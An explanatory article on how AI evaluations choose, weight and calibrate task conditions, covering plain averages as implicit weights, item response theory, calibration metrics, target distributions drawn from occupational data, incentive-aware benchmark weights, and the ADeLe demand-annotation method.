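# Choosing and weighting the conditions in an AI evaluation

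## What conditions, weights and calibration mean in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests an AI system on a set of tasks and turns the results into a score, a ranking or a prediction of how the system will do elsewhere. Developers use evaluations to compare models, companies use them to decide which model to buy, and regulators rely on them too. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025).

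The score depends on both the system and the evaluator, who decides which kinds of task to include, how much each kind counts and what the numbers on the scale refer to. Two evaluators with the same raw results can rank systems differently without either making an arithmetic mistake.

An item is a single scored question or task. A condition is a kind of task, context or setting that can have its own weight, such as short programming jobs or questions in Swahili. Two conditions can share the same items. For example, the programming benchmark BigCodeBench has a "complete" and an "instruct" version, which present the same problems in different prompt formats. The same model scores differently on the two, according to *Data*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab. A weight is the number that sets how much an item or a condition counts.

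### From items to a score

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into three steps. The evaluator selects items from a benchmark, scores the system's answer to each one, and aggregates the scores into a single number. To compute ordinary accuracy, the evaluator selects every item, scores each answer 1 or 0, and takes the mean.

Scoring many systems produces a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, which the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls the response matrix. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for AI agents to resolve, the table has 134 rows and 500 columns. The entries depend partly on judgment, since one evaluator may record pass or fail where another gives partial credit. Choosing which items to include adds more judgment, because leaving an item out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

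### A plain average is also a weighting

Taking the mean score over all tasks still weights each condition by its share of the tasks. If a test has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, its mean equals 0.8 times the mean score on the short tasks plus 0.2 times the mean score on the long ones. The evaluator has set weights of 80% and 20%, perhaps only because short tasks were easier to collect.

Suppose model A solves 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, while model B solves 70% and 60%. Put a weight w on short tasks and 1 − w on long ones:

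A = 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

B = 70w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 10w

Both models score 65 when short and long tasks have equal weight. A leads only if short tasks carry more than half the weight. On the test with 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, A leads by 80 to 68. With 20 short tasks and 80 long ones, B leads by 62 to 50, although neither model has changed. The ranking can reverse because A is better at short tasks and B is better at long ones. If A were better at both, no positive weights could put B first.

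The choice of weights can change which model leads a real leaderboard. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leading model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Few evaluators would defend the more lopsided weights, but the leader still changed in 12% of draws that stayed close to equal weights. The choice of which benchmarks to include affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

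In some evaluations, the weights hardly matter. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for genomic models, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, and 30 of the tasks are in one category, histone modifications. A plain average over tasks gives that category 30% of the weight. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gives it about 8%. Switching to the second method changed the scores of the 40 models by only 0.009 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

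Weighting categories equally is no more neutral than weighting items equally, and both rules are defensible for different purposes. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing workplace tasks, weights six occupational domains equally, on the principle that an agent ready for production must be competent in all of them. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement and operations has 23, so each human-resources task counts about twice as much as each procurement task. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online commerce, weights every query equally, so each task contributes in proportion to its number of queries.

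The purpose of an evaluation also determines whether uneven item counts are a fault. *New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The same average may estimate either one. The item counts are part of the definition of benchmark accuracy. When the average is used to estimate generalized accuracy, they are a guess about how common each kind of question is in that wider population, and the guess can be wrong.

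The scale used to score each task can also act as a hidden weight. A system that guesses will score about 25% on a four-option test but may score zero on an open-answer test. Averaging such raw scores may let some tasks dominate, so *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares four ways of rescaling them first.

### Where deliberate weights come from

An evaluator can set weights deliberately by asking experts to rate the items. Domain experts helped weight the components of each task's score in AlphaEval. Experts can also rate what an item requires instead of how important it is, as with the demand scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

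The main alternative is to fit the weights to predict something, such as how models rank on helpfulness or honesty. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) start from such a ranking. They give every benchmark item a weight and use an algorithm to adjust the weights until models that should rank higher tend to score higher.

Expert rating assumes that people can tell from an item what matters about it, for a machine as well as for a person. Fitting assumes that there is a trustworthy outcome to fit to and that the fitted pattern will hold for systems not used in the fit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes finding a trustworthy outcome as often the fundamental problem.

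Many evaluations mix weighting methods without much comment. For example, *EcomWriteBench* fits its weights for the different qualities of a text to human preferences, while the weight of each writing task depends on its number of queries.

### Calibrating a scale

Calibration has two easily confused meanings in this field. One is scale calibration, which means determining where test items and AI systems lie on a measuring scale. Percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, because 60% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 80% on an easy one.

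Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from human testing, places items and test-takers on the same line. In the two-parameter version that Hofmann and colleagues use, the chance that a system answers an item correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope, or discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. For a system one unit above the difficulty, it is 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if the slope is 2. An item with a steeper slope therefore better distinguishes systems just above its difficulty from systems just below it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds a parameter for guessing, which sets a minimum chance of a correct answer.

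The slope works as a weight. In the two-parameter model, once the items' parameters are known, a system's answers affect its estimated ability only through the sum of the slopes of the items it got right. Two systems with the same number of correct answers can therefore get different ability estimates. Li and colleagues found such cases with their own version of the curve.

The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference, θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Nor does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. The results alone therefore do not determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. The evaluator fixes both by convention, and has to use the same convention for every test that shares the scale.

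Suppose an evaluator splits a large pool of items in two and calibrates each half separately, using the same models. The models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on the first half's scale, and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 on the second half's scale. An item with difficulty 3 on the second scale is one standard deviation above the models' average ability, because (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so its difficulty on the first scale is 1. Li and colleagues use a similar method to join separately calibrated sets of items, which works because every model answered every item.

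Human testing has a long literature on the problem, which *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) covers under the names scaling, equating and linking. In AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and the time-horizon measure sets its scale by how long tasks take people.

### Calibrating and testing predictions

Probability calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a method gives a model an 80% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, and the model gets about 80 right, the method is well calibrated on those items. The choice of zero point on an ability scale doesn't affect this. An evaluator can also link two tests without error and still produce probabilities that are systematically too high.

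A fair check needs held-out data, meaning results that the evaluator uses only to test the weights and not to choose them. Without it, weights that fit chance patterns in old results would look as good as weights that capture lasting ones. What to hold out depends on the intended use. Gutierrez and colleagues hold out whole models because they want to know whether their weights can rank models that were not used in the fitting. Zhou and colleagues predict success on single items, and they hold out items at random, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks.

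Several measures summarize how good such predictions are:

- The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% earns 0.25.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ordering.
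- Expected calibration error (ECE) comes from sorting the predictions into bins. In each bin the evaluator takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items. Zhou and colleagues use ten bins of equal width.

Model A can show how these come apart. Let it attempt ten short tasks and get nine right, then ten long tasks and get four right. Three methods of prediction would fare as follows:

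| Predicted chance of success | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on short tasks, 40% on long tasks | 0.165 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 65% on every task | 0.228 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% on short tasks, 5% on long tasks | 0.228 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The constant 65% prediction has no calibration error, but it does not help predict which tasks model A will fail. The overconfident predictions in the last row rank the tasks as well as the best method does, but they are 35 percentage points too low on long tasks. The Brier score penalizes both faults, here by the same amount, so it cannot show which one a method has.

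Using model A's average accuracy to predict its success on single items means predicting 65% for every item. Zhou and colleagues note that this kind of prediction has an AUROC of 0.5 and is well calibrated only for items from the same distribution. If model A were given only long tasks, the prediction would still be 65%, but the model would succeed on 40% of them. Separate predictions for short and long tasks would stay calibrated after that change, as long as the model's success rate within each condition stayed the same.

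Often the aim is to order systems, not to predict single answers, and then the usual measure is rank correlation. Spearman's version compares each system's place in two orderings. For n systems without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical orderings give 1, and exactly reversed ones give −1. For four models that differ only in the order of the last two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Gutierrez and colleagues also report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, which in this small case is five out of six.

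Both measures would be the same if the top two models had swapped places instead. In *GENEB*, the rank correlation between averaging by task and averaging by category is 0.988 across the 40 models. This is strong evidence that the overall order held, but it says little about which model came first. For a buyer who will take only the best model, Sha and Zhao's finding that the leader changed in 38% of draws is more relevant.

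## Deciding which situations the score should stand for

A buyer, a researcher and a regulator may need different things from a score, so the evaluator first writes down the claim that the score has to support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts a standard procedure for this from educational testing to machine learning. After stating the claim, the evaluator lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

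The claim "This model can draft contracts" is too vague to settle any weights. "This model drafts contracts that a commercial lawyer would accept, across the requests that reach a mid-sized firm in a year" is more useful because it implies a target distribution, the mix of situations that the score should stand for. Someone can find out whether such a firm handles mostly leases or mostly mergers.

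The mix of tasks affects the score even when success on each task is measured perfectly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up 75% of the target distribution, the agent's true success rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. A test with equal numbers of each task would give 50%. Running that test a thousand times would make the 50% more precise but no closer to 35%.

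*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) formalizes the mismatch for the case where situations differ only in difficulty. It measures how far the difficulties in a benchmark would have to move, on average, to match the target distribution. This distance limits how much the gap between two models' scores on the benchmark can differ from the gap on the target. For an evaluator who knows nothing about the target, the paper proposes spreading items evenly from easiest to hardest. That is a reasonable default, but it depends on the scale, because items evenly spaced by failure rate are not evenly spaced on an IRT difficulty scale.

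### Two claims about coding

Showing that a model is "good at coding tests" takes a different mix of tasks from showing that it is "useful to working programmers". For the first claim, the benchmark itself is almost the target. The items in SWE-bench Verified all come from bug fixes in twelve popular Python repositories, so bug fixing has all the weight. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs.

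Microsoft developers surveyed for *Time Warp* (2025) spent about 12% of their working time on communication and meetings, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing new systems and 5% on code review. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites several surveys that put active coding at 11% to 16% of the week, and a figure of over 60% for a broad definition of coding that includes debugging and refactoring. An evaluator could defend either number as the weight for "coding", so defining each condition needs as much care as weighting it.

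A programmer's week is also different from what programmers ask an AI to do. Their most common use of AI is to get answers to questions about their code, according to a 2025 Stack Overflow survey that *RubberDuckBench* (2026) cites. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) examined code comments in which developers mention using AI. Few of those comments concerned bugs:

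| Source | What it counts | Share for bug fixing or debugging |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Test items | 100% |
| *Time Warp* | Working time | about 9% |
| GitHub comments, human annotation | Recorded uses of AI | 6.45% |
| GitHub comments, full dataset | Recorded uses of AI | 1.54% |

None of the last three rows is definitive. Developers may not leave a comment when AI helps them with a bug, so the GitHub figures could be too low. The two GitHub figures also differ by a factor of four, which shows how much they depend on who or what does the classifying.

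Even with the right mix, the score would support the second claim only if it also used the right standard of success. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of repositories in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They could reject a change for failing to work or for poor code quality, which automated tests do not check. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, however. They accepted only 68% of a comparison set of human-written changes that projects had already merged, so METR reports the AI results relative to that figure.

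### Where the mix can come from

Evaluators have four main sources for a target distribution: occupational surveys, records of real use, expert judgement and people's stated wishes.

The usual source of occupational data is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance and frequency. It covers the whole economy and does not depend on what AI can currently do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which makes up 7.6% of employment. By the paper's estimate, management is 88% digital but has 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but has 0.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that convenience explains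 the pattern, since programming tasks are easy to specify and check.

An evaluator who starts from an occupational survey still has to choose which occupations to include and how to weight them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, starts from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. From each sector it takes the predominantly digital occupations with the highest total pay, for 44 occupations in all. The public version has five tasks for each occupation, so a plain average over those tasks weights all the occupations equally, even though GDP and pay determined which ones were included.

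Records of real use are closer to the situations an AI system will meet, at least at first, but people use AI for what it already does well. If a model is bad at reading engineering drawings, engineers will stop asking, and the drawings will almost vanish from the records. The failure would then barely affect a score weighted by those records. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator for a related reason: new technologies can take years to spread.

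Experts can describe work that no database or log covers. For *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), specialists in recruitment and marketing explained how they divide their week and how important each task is. The benchmark tests information gathering, which takes over half of a recruiter's effort. The interviews also covered salary negotiations and career discussions with candidates, which the benchmark omits because Chen and colleagues had no automated way to test them. The score therefore stands for part of a recruiter's job, and a claim about "recruitment" would overstate it.

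Choosing tasks by what workers want AI to do can produce yet another mix. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. It keeps occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5 and ranks them by total pay. Reporters, for example, most want help checking facts against source material. *JobBench* compares this with the *GDPval* task for reporters, which is to edit an article from sources someone has already assembled.

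The best agent scored 45.9% on the main set of *JobBench*, while scores on *GDPval* were above 70%. That gap does not measure the effect of the mix of tasks alone, because *JobBench* tasks also have messier files and stricter grading. Workers' wishes are also a limited basis for choosing tasks, because a worker may most want to hand over a tedious duty that comes up twice a year, and the worker's employer or clients may have other priorities.

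### Weights for professions

The benchmarking platform Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for finance, law, healthcare, engineering, economics, and strategy and operations. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each index weights capabilities by how often they appear in real tasks in that field, using a classification of work activities like O*NET's. In the legal index, for example, legal knowledge counts for 30% and multi-step knowledge work for 25%. Using business software counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the legal one.

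The methodology gives the weights but not the frequency counts behind them, so an outsider cannot recalculate them. All the weights are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests that judgement played some part. "Non-hallucination", meaning the avoidance of invented facts, also fits the stated rule badly, because almost every professional task requires it and so it has no obvious frequency of its own. Its weight in the finance index rose from 5% in an earlier version of the methodology, Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, to 15% in the current one, although the stated rule is the same in both.

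The change is large enough to matter when two models have close scores. The extra ten points of weight came equally from business knowledge and reasoning. If one model leads another by 10 points on each of those and trails it by 30 on non-hallucination, the new weights would shift the gap by 4 points in the second model's favor. Claude Fable 5 led all six indexes at the launch, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* (July 2026), so the weights did not decide first place. The order of the lower-ranked models varied by profession.

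### Making room for rare, hard cases

A test that copies the target distribution exactly may contain very few rare cases. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, needed such cases to find the level of difficulty at which a system starts to fail. They drew a battery of about 20,000 items from existing benchmarks. An AI model first rated a sample of 200 items from each benchmark from 0 to 5 for the demands they make on 18 capabilities, such as working memory.

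They then set a target for the battery as a whole:

target share = 0.7 × observed share + 0.3 × flat share

If the flat part is spread evenly over the six levels, each level gets at least 5% of the battery. A level that appears in 1% of the sampled items would get 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 16.7% = 5.7%. The "observed" part comes from benchmark items, not from records of what people do at work, so the battery has the same gaps as the benchmarks. After Prunty and colleagues averaged two sets of ratings and merged overlapping capabilities, no item reached level 5 on any dimension, and few reached level 4.

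A plain average over such a battery would give rare, hard items too much weight, nearly six times their observed share in the example above. Prunty and colleagues avoid this by using the battery only to estimate each system's capabilities and taking the weights from a survey of 410 employees. Each employee picked their five most important work activities and divided 100 points among the capabilities that each activity needs. The survey also asked how many hours they spent on each activity, so that an activity's importance could differ from the time spent on it. An evaluator who wants an average can keep the additional hard items and reweight the results to correct for them.

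### Frequency, value and harm

Suppose a clinic wants an AI assistant and gets 1,000 requests a month, of three kinds. The figures below are invented, and the weights are rounded:

| Task | Requests | Value of each | Harm from an error | Weight by frequency | Weight by value | Weight by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letters | 900 | $2 | $1 | 90% | 46% | 8% |
| Billing questions | 90 | $20 | $10 | 9% | 46% | 8% |
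| Drug-interaction checks | 10 | $30 | $1,000 | 1% | 8% | 85% |

Model C gets 95% of the letters right, 90% of the billing questions and 60% of the drug checks. Model D gets 90% right on all three. If the tasks are weighted by frequency, C wins 94 to 90. If they are weighted by value, the two models tie at 90, and if they are weighted by harm, D wins 90 to 65.

The weights by value and by harm already include frequency, because each multiplies the number of requests by an amount of money. They differ in what they count for each request. More data could improve every number in the table, but the clinic would still have to decide whether it wants to save staff time or avoid injuring patients. That depends on what the score is for. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly argue that a benchmark can guide a policymaker's choice between weather models only if its scores reflect the consequences of the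 decisions that follow.

The clinic could price benefits and harms in one currency and add them up. This is sensible for a single decision-maker, but setting the prices requires the same judgement. *GDPval* values a task by multiplying the hours an expert needs by the median wage for the occupation, so an hour of a care worker's time counts for less than an hour of a lawyer's, however much the person receiving care values it. The clinic could also require a minimum score on the drug checks instead of weighting them, because in any weighted average, enough good letters can make up for a dangerous mistake.

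Real results show the same divergence on a smaller scale. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of an AI system's work on the public *GDPval* tasks per unit of energy. Production work, such as planning factory schedules, yielded about 20% less money per unit of energy than protective-service work, but saved 23% more expert time. The paper weights each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and its own share of that sector's employment. It leaves out wages because they already help set each task's dollar value and would otherwise count twice.

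### When developers respond to the score

The discussion so far has treated AI systems as fixed, so the evaluator only had to describe them. But a prominent score also affects what developers work on next. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask which weights would do the most good once developers respond to them. They adapt a principal–agent model, a standard economic tool for situations where one party sets the rewards and another decides where to put its effort. In their version, the benchmark designer publishes the weights, and an AI lab trains its model to score well.

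With a single item, the model has five quantities. The designer picks the weight v, the lab's reward for each extra point. Society values each point at w. The item's improvability, x, is high when training raises the score with little effort. Two identical training runs can produce different scores, so the model also includes noise, s, which is the variance of the score for a given amount of effort. Finally, r measures how much the lab dislikes risk.

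The lab keeps training until another unit of effort costs more than it earns. At that point it has raised its expected score by xv, at a cost of ½xv². The uncertain reward burdens the lab with a further cost of ½rsv². The total benefit to society, after both costs, is

W = wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

A small increase in v changes this total at the rate wx − xv − rsv. The total is highest where that rate is zero, which gives

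v* = xw / (x + rs)

If an item has a social value of 10, with x at 4 and rs at 1, the best weight is 8 and the total benefit is 160. A weight of 10, the item's full value, would lower the benefit to 150 because the lab would bear too much risk. For an item with the same value that is harder to improve and noisier, with x at 1 and rs at 4, the best weight is only 2. If there were no noise, or the lab did not mind risk, the best weight would be 10 in both cases, so in this model difficulty of improvement alone is no reason to cut an item's weight.

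For many items at once, the formula becomes

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

The vector w lists the social value of each item, and Σ holds the noise in each score and how strongly that noise is correlated across scores. M holds the improvability of each item and the spillovers between items, since training for one can raise the score on another. Mw is the social value of the improvements that rewarding each item would produce, including spillovers. The first factor, (M + rΣ)⁻¹, adjusts for costs and reduces the weights most where noise is large compared with improvability.

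Because of spillovers, an item can deserve weight even if nobody values it for itself. Suppose two items each have an improvability of 2, a spillover of 1 between them, and independent noise with rs equal to 1. If society values the first item at 1 and the second at 0, the best weights are 0.625 and 0.125. The second item gets some weight because rewarding it also improves the first, and because splitting the reward between two independent scores reduces the lab's risk.

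These weights serve a different purpose from the ones earlier in this section. A buyer comparing finished models wants each task weighted by its value to them, and has no reason to discount a valuable task because labs find it risky to train for. A designer who wants to steer future training might have reason to discount it. A single published score cannot serve both the buyer and the designer well unless noise and risk are small.

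The model also assumes a single lab whose reward rises steadily with its score. Haupt and colleagues extend it to two labs competing for a prize that goes to the higher score. The formula keeps its form, but a new constant replaces r, and this constant can be negative if the prize is large enough. In that case, the advice about noise reverses and noisier items should get more weight. This is because a large prize pushes both labs to spend too much on a race that only one can win, and noise weakens that incentive. Leaderboards often resemble such a race more than a reward that rises steadily with the score, so this seriously limits the simple rule.

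### Auditing a real set of items

Haupt and colleagues then made rough estimates of the three ingredients for the items in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. For social value, they used the WORKBank survey. An AI model named the five work activities most closely related to each item, and the item's value came from how much workers want AI to automate or assist with those activities. For improvability, they used versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had different amounts of each kind of training. For noise, they compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed.

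In the automation version, only 6% of the items' links to work activities led to activities where workers welcome both automation and assistance. Between 27% and 29% led to activities where workers want little or no AI involvement. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items scored lower on both measures of social value than at least one general-knowledge item. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the items, so weighting the items equally may encourage labs to concentrate on that method. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, had about three times as much noise as MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

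The result for mathematics depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Workers' preferences leave out consumers, firms, students and scientists, as well as safety and long-run innovation, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. A scientist who needs proofs would value mathematics items very differently from an office worker deciding which duties to hand over. The ranking of items is also sensitive to the matching method. When a different AI model matched the items to activities, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. Weighting the five matched activities equally, instead of giving the closest match the most weight, reduced the correlation for automation to 0.33. The finding that general-knowledge items rank above mathematics items was more robust. It held when two people did the matching by hand, though this check covered only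 28 items.

The estimates of cost and noise come from two unrelated families of models, all far smaller than today's leading ones. The cost estimates also make fine-tuning look cheaper than it is, because the price of a fine-tuning example covers generating the example but not the computing time to train on it, while the price of pretraining is entirely computing time.

Noise could shrink in larger models as they master the easy items, or grow as evaluations move to harder ones. To find out which, someone would have to train a leading model several times with different random seeds, and no such set of models is publicly available. Haupt and colleagues do not claim to know the answer, and they do not calculate a recommended set of weights.

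## Annotating what each task demands

Two items from the same situation can be hard for different reasons. One question about a contract may need specialist legal knowledge, while another needs only careful reading of a long document. An evaluator who knows what each item requires can turn those requirements into conditions, such as "items that need advanced reasoning but little knowledge", and weight them separately. The requirements may also help explain why a model failed an item.

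Zhou and colleagues published a detailed example of how to collect this information in *Nature* in 2026, the annotated-demand-levels method (ADeLe). They wrote 18 rubrics, applied them to more than 16,000 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 language models on the items. The models were OpenAI models, Meta's LLaMA models and small models based on DeepSeek-R1, all from early 2025 or before.

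### Choosing the dimensions and writing the rubrics

Eleven of the 18 dimensions are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Zhou and colleagues adapted them from earlier lists based on human intelligence testing, animal cognition and AI research. Another five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

The remaining two describe things that make an item harder but aren't abilities. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have already appeared online, in textbooks or in tests. Volume is how long a competent person would need to complete it. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, a nineteenth measure, unguessability, needs no rubric because it depends on the number of answer options.

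Each rubric defines its dimension and describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, with example tasks for each. For quantitative reasoning, naming the capital of Japan is at level 0, working out the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount is at level 2, and solving a second-order differential equation is at level 4. The rubrics are also designed to keep the dimensions separate. For example, jargon alone does not raise an item's level for verbal comprehension, because jargon is a matter of knowledge.

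Most of the steps on the volume scale are tenfold. Level 2 covers 1 to 10 minutes, level 3 covers 10 to 100, and level 4 covers 100 to 1,000. On the other scales, Zhou and colleagues intend level *l* to mean that a random group of 10^*l* people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. An item could therefore be at level 2 (a group of 100) even if only about 3% of people could solve it, and at level 1 (a group of 10) if about 26% could.

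The rubrics probably don't achieve this. Surely more than 26% of adults could work out the price of the discounted shirt, which would put that question at level 1 or below. The levels come from written descriptions, not from testing people on the items. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) addresses this by converting the levels into estimated success rates for the world population.

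### Rating the items and checking agreement

Rating every item on every rubric takes about 290,000 judgments, too many for a human panel. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for most of them. Each prompt contained one rubric, one item, and instructions to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 0 to 5.

People rated a sample of 50 items for each dimension, first separately and then through the Delphi method, a structured way for a panel to reach consensus. To measure agreement, Zhou and colleagues used an index called r_WG. In its usual form it is

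r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from random ratings)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and ratings that vary as much as random ones give 0. The human raters averaged 0.83 before they conferred, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels on a six-level scale. GPT-4o's agreement with the panel's consensus averaged 0.86. It was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences, also one of the dimensions on which the human raters agreed least with one another.

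These figures are good, but the index makes some dimensions look easier to rate than they are, because it compares the raters with random guessing, not with someone who gives every item the same level. GPT-4o's agreement with the panel on verbal expression was 0.94, but nearly every multiple-choice question is at level 1 under that rubric, so two raters could agree on most items without reading them closely.

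The panel thought a question about the results of fertilization needed no knowledge of applied science, but GPT-4o put it at level 4. For a problem about the heat capacity of sulfur dioxide, the panel chose level 2 and GPT-4o chose 4. When the two differed by at least two levels on an item's most demanding dimension, GPT-4o's rating was always higher. This suggests that GPT-4o tends to overrate demands, which would shift the whole scale without necessarily changing the order of the items.

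GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might have misrated the same items it answered incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this. The correlation between its rating errors and its wrong answers averaged −0.06 across the dimensions, although with only 50 items per dimension the individual values ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Using another model as the rater also made little difference. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the panel was 0.83, and even a much smaller LLaMA model reached 0.74. When they shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, the agreement between GPT-4o's new and old ratings was 0.92.

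However, agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard questions are for students agreed better with one another than with the students' actual results. On narrower rating tasks, the eight language models in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) did well overall but sometimes missed some of the evidence in a passage that a question required. An evaluator therefore needs some human ratings for each new kind of item.

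### From ratings to an ability profile

The next step is to run a model on the items and plot its success rate against the demand level, one dimension at a time. Suppose it solves 98% of items at level 1 of logical reasoning, 94% at level 2, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its ability in logical reasoning is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities make up its profile.

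Most items place several demands at once, so a model may fail a level-3 reasoning item because it lacks knowledge. Evaluators can't rely on comparing items that differ only in reasoning, because six levels on 19 dimensions give about 600 trillion combinations, and most of them have no items. Zhou and colleagues instead use "dominant slices". For logical reasoning at level 3, they keep only the items rated 3 on logical reasoning and no higher than 3 on any other dimension.

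This rule depends on a 3 for reasoning being comparable to a 3 for knowledge. Prunty and colleagues use the same kind of rubric and say explicitly that they don't assume levels are equivalent across capabilities. If level 3 for knowledge were much harder than level 3 for reasoning, many failures in the reasoning slice would still be due to missing knowledge.

Fitting the curve requires further choices about weight. The slices range in size from 1 item to 4,140. Zhou and colleagues give every level with at least 100 items the same weight, and smaller levels proportionally less. They also add an artificial point of zero success at level 20, which carries half the total weight. This point has little effect on a steep curve, which would already be close to zero at that level, but it can pull a flat curve down.

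Finally, they define ability as the area under the curve, which roughly equals the 50% point for a model that almost always succeeds when demands are near zero. The two can differ for weak models such as Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model that often repeats the prompt instead of answering it.

Testing a large model on the full set of items can take hundreds of GPU-hours or more. Zhou and colleagues therefore also offer a 6,179-item version, which leaves out many items with nearly identical demands. The smaller set gave similar profiles.

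### Predicting success on single items

A good annotation should help predict which items a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They also trained forests on other ratings of the same items. The table gives their average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

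| Ratings the forest uses | Held-out items | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The same without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The overall difficulty rating comes from asking GPT-4o to rate how difficult each question is from 1 to 5. The full set of scales does much better than this single rating on held-out items, but its lead shrinks from 0.109 to 0.048 on held-out benchmarks, so much of its advantage depends on having seen similar items. Rubrics do not always improve results. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a rubric with examples for overall difficulty, the AUROC on held-out items fell from 0.729 to 0.704.

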